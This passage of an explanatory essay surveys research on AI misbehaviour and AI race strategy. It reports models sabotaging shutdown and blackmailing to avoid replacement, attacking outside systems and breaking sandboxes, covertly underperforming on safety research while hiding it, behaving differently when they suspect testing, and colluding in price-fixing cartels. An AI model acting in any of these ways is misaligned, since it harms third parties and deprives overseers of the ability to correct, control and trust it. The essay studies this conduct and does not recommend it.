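| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
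| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. A model that leaves outsiders alone because it can't get at them may attack them when it becomes more capable, even if its goals stay the same. The attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 might have scored higher in longer tests, since it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

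But the later Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, so greater ability doesn't always bring more attacks. Anthropic's replication of its Mythos 5 incident shows a smaller improvement. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Shutdown and blackmail tests

In 2025, researchers tested more directly for the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

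Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept being switched off. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. A later Palisade paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), found that some newer models interfered with shutdown even when told not to, in up to 97% of runs in some conditions. Ambiguity therefore explained the original result for o3 fairly well, but not all the later results. Even those are compatible with a model that had learned to put finishing its work above almost everything else and placed no value on its own survival.

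Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models in charge of email at an invented company. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. In another, it did so in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

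The scenario was contrived, as Anthropic acknowledged. It placed the threat and the means of blackmail side by side and left few other options, so the 96% figure is almost useless as an estimate of how often blackmail would happen in an office. Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), compared research of this kind to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They complained that researchers relied too much on anecdotes, used too few control conditions and were too quick to describe behaviour in terms of wants and intentions.

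Some of the 2026 experiments deal with these complaints better. Järviniemi and colleagues started from something a model had actually done, changed one part of the situation at a time and compared several models.

### The assigned task and goals of the system's own

What an AI will do next depends a great deal on whether it is reckless or ambitious. A reckless agent harms people when they are useful or in the way, and has no reason to continue once its task is over. An ambitious agent, which has goals of its own, might behave well on every task while it waits for a better opportunity.

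Nearly all the evidence from the incidents points to recklessness. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their exercises, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Some of the models tried to stop the task. The agent in AISI's test enlisted other agents and tried to cover its tracks, but it did both to solve the exercise. Anthropic reached a similar view of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as "fairly confident" that the model misbehaved because it was trying to do what users had asked, by means they didn't want.

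This is still instrumental convergence, since even an agent whose only goal is to find a hidden file has a reason to want accounts, money and allies. It is a limited form because the agents in these incidents sought what would help with their immediate task, while the theory also predicts that capable agents with longer-term goals would want power to keep in reserve.

A newer test measures how often models exceed the access they were given. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and checked whether they would use credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The gap suggests that capable models don't necessarily take whatever is within reach.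 The test doesn't show why models used the outside credentials or files.

Sabotage of safety research would be better evidence of hidden goals, because it could help an AI avoid correction without helping it with its task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage, although two of them often refused to do safety research. In later tests, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to produce output that misrepresented its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. These results are a reason to keep testing, but they come from a few scenarios and don't show what, if anything, the models were trying to protect.

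Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned unprompted during training about how its actions would affect later versions of itself. This is closer to what Bostrom called goal-content integrity. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, so it was hardly seeking power. But Apollo warns that a model with bad goals could protect them by the same reasoning, and its developers might see only good behaviour.

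### How consistent the failures are

A different reading of AI failures is that many of them don't serve any goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes at random. They define incoherence as

incoherence = error from variance / total error

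Hägele and colleagues measured the incoherence of models' failures on a scale from 0, for a model that always fails in the same way, to 1, for a model that is right on average but scatters around the right answer. Failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less so in others. The researchers conclude that future AIs may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

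The incoherence measure is easy to apply to a yes-or-no failure. If an attack is scored as 1 and restraint, the right answer, as 0, a model that attacks with probability *p* has an average squared error of *p*. Bias accounts for *p*² of that error and variance for *p*(1 − *p*), so the model's incoherence, the share due to variance, is 1 − *p*. A model that attacked in 10% of identical runs would have an incoherence of 0.9, as one would expect of an accident.

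With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs, so its incoherence on this measure was 0. Such a consistent failure on a long task goes against the general pattern that Hägele and colleagues found. The unreleased model in Anthropic's incidents fits the pattern better, since it stopped in the original run but continued in most of the reruns. AISI's 100 exercises don't show whether the failures are consistent, because a 32% rate could mean that a model has a 32% chance of attacking in each exercise or that it always attacks in about a third of them.

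An agent can also behave consistently without wanting anything beyond its task. One that always did whatever seemed most likely to finish the task would score 0 for incoherence. The finding that failures are often incoherent weakens the case for AIs with stable hidden goals, but it is less reassuring about recklessness, because an attack on someone's computer does the same harm even if the agent would have left it alone on another day.

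### Suspicion of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse or better than it otherwise would. It may attack if it thinks the people and computers around it are fake, since no one would suffer, but it may hold back if it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

The first kind of suspicion complicates the results for GPT-6 Astra. In AISI's exercises, it correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. OpenAI says that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own evaluations, while AISI found that Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings could be true if Astra attacked mainly because it had recognized the simulation. But the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and an AI that ignores rules whenever it believes nothing is at stake could do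 real harm if it is ever wrong about that.

Suspicion of being tested makes it hard to tell how much the newer Anthropic models have improved. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of its conduct) in only 2% of runs, though it identified one 45% of the time when asked about the purpose of the exercise. The later Anthropic models were much more suspicious and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the drop in attacks to better values. Mythos 5.2, which did well in the sandbox test, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security.

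OpenAI similarly added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The attack rate in a test may therefore exaggerate the danger if it is high or hide it if it is low.

Mythos 5's real attacks are important partly because they happened outside a simulation. The maintainer, the student and the 15 infected systems were all real, and the model was wrong whenever it claimed otherwise. Models also mistake ordinary work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic included signs that a model thought it was in one. They recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says nothing around it is real.

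## What current AI systems have learned to prefer among nations, companies and people

Mythos 5 gave little weight to the programmer it attacked, but a model can disregard a stranger during a task and still have preferences about people. The claim that a capable AI wouldn't care about human rivalries assumes an AI whose final goals leave people out, such as one built to make paperclips. Today's language models don't start with such a goal. Companies train them on human writing and judgements, which are full of views about which countries, firms and people are better than others.

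### Where a model's opinions come from

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. A model predicting the end of a football report does better if it can tell which team the writer supports, so it learns many partialities that nobody chose to teach it. The training text is also unbalanced. Reddit is one source, and Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that its users are very unrepresentative of the wider population.

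Developers then reward the model for answers that people rate highly. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models' values with human ones and finds that most leading models are close to the extreme that society most approves of and far from the typical person. Models that companies keep private deviated about twice as far as openly released ones. The paper explains this as training amplifying the human preferences that people describe most favourably.

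A model could earn high ratings by caring about what its raters care about, or by learning what they like to hear. Asking it about its values doesn't easily show which it has done, because it would give much the same answers either way.

### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known measurements come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, showed them in pairs to 23 models, and asked which outcome each model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked each question again with the order reversed, since models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

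They then looked for a utility function that would account for the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If *x* is better by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

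This worked better for more capable models. The largest models showed circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, in fewer than 1% of the sampled cases. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

To compare lives, they varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each country:

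*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

The exchange rate is the number of lives from one country that are worth as much, on these curves, as one life from another. GPT-4o's exchange rate was about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones, though its answer to a direct question might be that it has no such preference.

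An exchange rate of ten to one can result from only a slight preference between countries. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate is *e* raised to the power of (difference in *b*) / *a*. With a difference of 0.5, the rate is 1.6 to one if *a* is 1, and 12 to one if *a* is 0.2. A low *a* means that the model hardly distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred, so it takes many extra lives to outweigh even a slight preference.

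Newer models give unequal answers too. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, an informal replication by Arctotherium covering race and sex, found only one model that valued people roughly equally, xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Arctotherium suspected that xAI had intended this.

### Changing the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created the hierarchy of countries. They gave GPT-4o the same kind of comparison on a five-point scale with "No preference" at the midpoint, and it chose the midpoint for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, the hierarchy came back.

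This may mean that GPT-4o values everyone equally and breaks ties in a consistent but meaningless way, like a shopper who always takes the left-hand of two identical tins. Or it may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer, while the forced choice reveals a preference that would affect its decisions. Khan and colleagues favour something closer to the first reading, describing the answers as largely constructed in response to how the question is put. Their result shows that the original figures can't be taken at face value, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it had one rescue ship and two sinking ferries, where doing nothing would be the worst choice.

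They also made changes that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of the answer options. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey data.

Trhlik and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of change by giving five models the same choices as part of different jobs, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the jobs was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other jobs.

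The broad order of the outcomes changed very little, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. Models reliably put preventing a nuclear war far above receiving a little money. The finer ranking varied, including whose life counted for more. So the models do have some preferences about human affairs, but there is little reason to think that any of them has a fixed ranking of nations.

On questions of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or more beautiful people, a French, a Chinese and an American model all leaned towards the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries) rather than simply favouring their developers' countries. We can't tell from these answers whether a Chinese model would take China's side in a trade dispute. There is even less evidence on whether models favour their own developer's business.

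Two other papers found similar instability. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), models gave amounts that people in different countries should receive for an hour's delay. The amounts differed between models, and for some models they also changed with the wording. The paper treats some differences between countries as reasonable, since wages and the costs of a delay vary. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compares 100 graded series of statements with 30 fixed statements. A model that prefers saving ten people to some prize, for example, should also prefer saving twenty. According to the paper, the results cast doubt on whether models have coherent values that extend to new cases.

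### Whether a preference motivates anything

People often prefer one outcome to another without acting on the preference. A television viewer may hope that a stranger wins a quiz show and soon forget the result. A final goal is supposed to be more than this kind of preference, because an agent acts to achieve it.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The researchers first measured seven models' preferences over nationalities, religions, animal species and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent by that standard. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving a number of people of one nationality. A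 panel of other AI models compared pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the panel preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do excellent work, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

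The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other results rule out the simple explanations that the models couldn't write any better or that the panel couldn't tell the difference. In this test, a preference for saving Japanese lives didn't make a model try harder than a preference for saving American lives did.

The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, though. A preference could also affect what a model chooses without affecting how hard it works. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest. An AI deciding where to send medicine could therefore favour one country even if it never worked harder to help that country.

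### Fighting for an assigned country

Models behave much more like partisans when given a side. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use |
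|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that gave something up, however badly it was losing. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The format may also have contributed, since a player trying to win a game has less reason to concede than a leader responsible for real cities. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites an earlier simulation of a US-China crisis in which models were more aggressive than national security experts.

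The models also deceived each other. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. Once nuclear weapons were involved, it often went further than it had announced.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the circumstances. It was so restrained without a deadline that it lost every game against the other models, but it reached tactical nuclear use in every game with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign, which escalated to all-out war through a random accident built into the simulation. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. Still, a model with a settled attitude to its country's survival would be unlikely to change its behavior this much.

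Each model also played a game against a copy of itself, with each copy trying to win for its country. This is hard to explain if the model had its own goal for either country.

### Competing for profit

The testing company Andon Labs has models run simulated vending machines for a year. In the competitive version, it tells them that they are rivals at the same location and that only the most profitable will continue, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*, which quotes the instructions.

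TechCrunch described one contest in an article quoted by Reece (2026). The models were paying $1.50 for each bottled drink, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell for less than $2.15. It then charged $2.14. Suppose three machines share 300 customers who always buy from the cheapest. If all three keep the agreement, each earns 100 × $0.65 = $65, but a machine that undercuts the others by a cent earns 300 × $0.64 = $192. The extra profit was reason enough for Sol to break the agreement, even without ill will towards its competitors.

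Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel with all three of its competitors, including an Anthropic model and a Google model. It evidently had no objection to working with another company's AI. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while its GPT rival broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 had recognised that fixing prices might be illegal and later moved towards doing so anyway.

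A model's instructions don't fully determine how it competes. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and no longer lied about refunds or used supplies to control a competitor, as they had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found some of the old conduct again in Fable 5, which planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. When Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

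The games suggest that models adopt rivalry as a role. They will serve whichever country or business the instructions name, and its opponent just as readily. Models do have their own styles of competing, such as a readiness to bluff or break agreements, and training changes these from one version to the next. If a model kept helping its old side after the game, in an unrelated task and without being asked, that would be better evidence of rivalry as a goal.

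While an AI is playing a role, that role can lead it to do as much damage as a goal would. An AI that has no goals for either country in a war could still escalate the war if it were instructed to act as a general, and it would then follow the rivalry very closely.

### Worse work for a cause the model doubts

Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a related effect in more serious work. OpenAI staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research into making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version, without saying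 that it was holding back. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts. Some of the tasks seemed unpleasant, such as teaching a model to evade the systems that monitor it, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. A system that gave no weight to human concerns and aimed only to finish its task would have had no reason to do worse because of the work's purpose.

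This is some evidence of concern but not of alignment, because the model withheld effort from the people it was working for and let them think it had tried. If the research was meant to make AI safer, holding back may have worked against the people the model was supposedly worried about. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Astra also puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did, as Transformer notes, so its written doubts may be a poor guide to what caused the drop.

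The same model often attacked outsiders in AISI's simulated exercises. If Astra has moral concerns, they affect some kinds of work much more than others.

### Teaching values that carry over

Developers would like a model to apply its values in situations that its training never covered. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for ways to achieve this after finding that earlier Claude models would resort to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. Anthropic's shorter post on the work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, reports that training on cases very like the blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail. But the model did no better on a separate assessment of its conduct, so it had apparently learned only how to behave in one kind of story.

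Explanations worked better than examples alone. On one version of the test, training the model on good answers without ethical reasoning lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while including the reasoning lowered it to 3%, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*. Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas also helped, although the model faced no dilemma itself in those cases. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice helped as much as 85 million tokens of cases that imitated the test.

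Anthropic also had success with documents about its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and with stories about admirable AIs, neither of which resembled the tests. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn something broader than a list of approved responses, though the tests were still dilemmas that researchers had invented.

Models can also pick up values much earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch on varying amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs made the models' answers worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but didn't remove them. What people write about AI may therefore influence what AIs value, in which case their goals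 would be connected to human affairs.

### What greater capability might change

We have some reason to expect values like these to last. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences, were more averse to gaining power by coercion, and were less willing to have their preferences changed. Bostrom predicted that capable agents would try to preserve their goals. An AI that cared about people when it became powerful would then have a reason to keep caring about them, and the same reason to keep any unfair preferences it had picked up.

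Other results point in the opposite direction. Of the five models Trhlik and colleagues tested, the smallest changed its answers least from one setting to another, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only leading commercial system, changed them most. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but Sonnet's greater ability clearly didn't make its preferences steadier. Fable 5 also went back to using tactics that Opus 4.8 had dropped. Mazeika and colleagues think models' values become more alike because the models learn from much of the same text. If so, a system that learned mainly from succeeding at long tasks might keep less of what it had absorbed from human writing.

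A more capable AI would also have options it never had in training. Suppose a model has learned to want people to say they are satisfied. While it can only answer questions, the best way to get this is to answer them well. If it could influence people's moods or decide who got to respond, the same preference could lead it to do something its developers would hate. This is why Soares thinks concern for people is so hard to make durable. Experiments on today's models can't rule out this kind of failure, because those models don't have such options.

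Even if an AI kept caring about people, it might not care about them equally. In the earlier example, an AI that was content with a fixed amount of science and energy left enough for two nations to have a welfare of 3.7 each. If the AI valued nation A ten times as highly as nation B, it would leave A with 5.3 and B with 0.5. Such an AI would favor one side in a human rivalry, and the people of nation B might prefer an indifferent AI.

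## What indifference implies for states and companies racing to build AI

A misaligned AI that was indifferent to people would treat its builder's country no better than any other. Some people conclude that it doesn't matter who builds such a system. A September 2026 opinion article in the Bangor Daily News, *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence*, expresses a similar view in its title. Three days later, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

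"Nobody wins" is a fair description of the race if the AI is misaligned, but Trump's version is closer to the truth if the AI does what its owners want. A country deciding whether to race has to consider both possibilities, and racing can change how likely each one is.

### A model of the race

Suppose that two countries are trying to build a superintelligence and that one of them will succeed. From one country's point of view, its own aligned AI is worth 1, the rival's aligned AI is worth *v*, and a misaligned AI is worth 0 whoever builds it. If *p* is the chance that the AI is aligned and *w* is the country's chance of winning, the race is worth

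expected value = *p*(*w* + (1 − *w*)*v*)

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the model. If *v* is 0.5, *p* is 0.6 and each country is equally likely to win, the expected value is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If the country raced harder by spending more and testing less, *w* would rise to 0.8 and the expected value would be 0.9*p*. Racing harder would therefore raise the expected value only if *p* stayed above 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *v*.

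| Value of the rival's aligned AI (*v*) | Expected value without racing | Racing pays only if *p* stays above |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A country that would be almost as happy with a rival's aligned AI as with its own should be willing to give up very little safety to win. A country that gives *v* a negative value should be willing to give up a great deal of safety, but it would also have to hope that a rival about to win loses control of its AI, which is hard to defend if a misaligned AI would kill everyone.

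The AI's indifference explains only the zero, which is the same for both countries because a misaligned AI would be equally bad for each. It doesn't affect *p*, *w* or *v*, but rivalry affects all three. Hurried developers have less time for safety tests, which lowers *p*. Years of threats and sanctions could lower *v*, because a hostile winner would probably treat the loser worse. Even the zero may be the same for both countries only in the end, since an AI that still needs people might favour whichever country is more useful to it, or play one off against the other.

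Winning matters less if misalignment is more likely. The difference between certain victory and certain defeat is *p*(1 − *v*), which is 0.3 in the original example but only 0.05 if *p* is 0.1. In the original example, raising *p* by ten percentage points is worth 2.5 times as much as raising *w* by ten points. Someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that *p* is close to zero has almost nothing to gain from the race and would rather nobody built the AI, an option the model leaves out. An even race is worth 0.45 to the country in the original example, so the country should prefer an agreement not to build a superintelligence if the agreement is worth more than that.

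The model also assumes that both countries are equally careful. Suppose instead that a country's own AI has a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 40% chance, and that the country would be equally happy with either AI if it was aligned. The country still has a reason to want to win, because its AI is more likely to be aligned. But even if racing raised its chance of winning from 50% to 80%, the country would be worse off if racing also cut its own AI's chance of being aligned to below 52.5%.

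### The case for leading

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as a leading supporter of the view that a coalition of democracies must build superintelligence first and use it to protect itself from authoritarian states. Supporters of this view think that a race is inevitable and that relying on international cooperation may be dangerously naive.

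This argument is mostly about AIs that do what their owners want, so the AI's indifference doesn't refute it. A government that jails its critics could use an obedient superintelligence to find and jail more of them. For someone who expects this from a rival, *v* is low and winning is worth a considerable risk.

A lead can also make the AI safer. A country two years ahead could spend a year on safety research and still finish first, whereas a country one month ahead could not. So the case for having a lead differs from the case for going as fast as possible.

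Trump did not make this distinction in September. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and wouldn't slow down, because China wanted to stop American progress. In the model, a large lead is a reason to be more careful. If the country already has a 90% chance of winning and racing would raise this to 95%, *p* has to stay above about 0.58 for racing to be worthwhile, so even a small loss of safety would cancel the benefit. Trump's reasoning would be stronger if a short delay would erase most of the lead.

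### Why racing might defeat itself

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

If both are true, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. In that last case, the state couldn't be sure of winning either. Even a fairly small risk of war can make racing a mistake. If racing reduced *p* only to 0.55 in the original example, the expected value of racing would be 0.495.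 A 10% chance of a war that left the country with nothing would lower that value below the 0.45 the country could expect without racing.

The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that the AI would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise rivals could catch up or intervene. But developers would also find the AI hardest to control during such rapid growth. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Their argument addresses people who expect superintelligence to be powerful enough to justify a race, so it is weaker against people who expect gradual progress and want a general technological lead.

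They call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would rather hold back if the other did and would race only if it expected the other to. The model can produce either one, depending on how much a race reduces safety. In this table, *v* is 0.5, a country that races alone has an 80% chance of winning, and *p* is 0.6 if neither races. If racing reduces safety a little, *p* falls to 0.55 when one country races and 0.5 when both do. If it reduces safety more, *p* falls to 0.45 when one races and 0.4 when both do.

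| Who races | Value to country A if racing costs a little safety | Value to country A if racing costs more safety |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Only A | 0.495 | 0.405 |
| Only B | 0.330 | 0.270 |
| Both countries | 0.375 | 0.300 |

If racing reduces safety only a little, A should race whatever B does, and both countries end up with 0.375 instead of 0.45. If racing reduces safety more, A should race only if it expects B to. On these figures, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to do the same. Greater danger can therefore make cooperation easier, provided both governments recognise it and can check on each other.

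Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a superintelligence project. They expect it to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, as in past cases where arms inspections worked. Events since 2024 make this harder to believe. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI is starting to help build its successors across the industry. An inspector would have to distinguish work on next year's product from the final stages of a race to superintelligence.

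In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of sabotage, rather than trust, to restrain states. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by corrupting a training run or bombing a data centre. The rivals wouldn't need to know whether the AI was aligned, because it would endanger everyone if its builders lost control, and the builders could use it against the rivals if they kept control.

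In the original example, a country whose rival was certain to win would have an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, while sabotage that restored an even race would bring it back to 0.45. The country would have a reason to sabotage its rival if it expected retaliation to reduce that payoff by less than 0.15. If both countries knew this, neither would expect to gain much from a sprint.

Deterrence of this kind requires states to notice a dangerous project in time and to agree on what counts as one. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining such a project among the problems that have no tidy technical solution. They recommend that states say in advance how they would escalate, make their data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. Without such measures, a state might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Katzke and Futerman worry that a state might attack because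 it believed, perhaps wrongly, that the fighting would stay limited.

### Who controls an aligned AI

An aligned AI does what somebody wants, but that person may not care about the public's interests. People who try to seize power today need soldiers, police officers and officials to obey them, and any of these can refuse. An AI that could do those jobs and obeyed a small group would remove much of this protection. Better alignment wouldn't help if it only made the AI more obedient to the group.

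Katzke and Futerman argue that even a fully controlled superintelligence would probably undermine American democracy, because whoever controlled it would have unprecedented power at home. A race makes this worse by encouraging the government to work fast and in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

For an ordinary citizen, then, a national victory isn't always worth 1. Suppose it is worth 1 if the elected government keeps control of the AI but only 0.2 if a faction uses it to seize power. If a secret race raises the chance of a seizure from 10% to 30%, the average value of victory falls from 0.92 to 0.76. With the other numbers as in the original example, the race would leave the citizen slightly worse off even if it had no effect on *p*. The faction's leaders would calculate differently and might be very keen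 to race.

This possibility is a strong reason to think it matters who builds the AI. It matters which country builds it, which people there can give it orders, and who can stop them. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed helping China's AI industry during what he thought might be a critical period. He also wanted laws to protect civil liberties in democracies, which he thought could abuse powerful AI too.

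### How competition for profit shapes the AI

An AI might have no interest in its developer's profits and still have goals it acquired because the developer was trying to make money. Similarly, a breeder who wants to win dog shows might choose the puppies with the flattest faces. The dogs don't care about winning, but the breeder's choices leave them with flat faces and trouble breathing.

Customers pay for AI that completes long tasks with little help, so companies have a reason to reward models for completing them. If the rewards don't distinguish honest success from a convincing shortcut, the models may learn to take shortcuts. A company could look for this problem before releasing a model, but its competitors would be selling theirs in the meantime.

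The model of the race applies to companies too. Members of the public might be almost as happy with an aligned AI from one company as with one from its competitor, so *v* could be 0.9 for them. For a company's shareholders it might be 0.2, because the competitor would get the profits. If racing would raise the company's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, it would benefit the shareholders as long as *p* stayed above about 0.43, but it would benefit the public only if *p* stayed above 0.58. If *p* is between those figures, the public has a reason to stop the company from racing, even though racing would benefit its shareholders.

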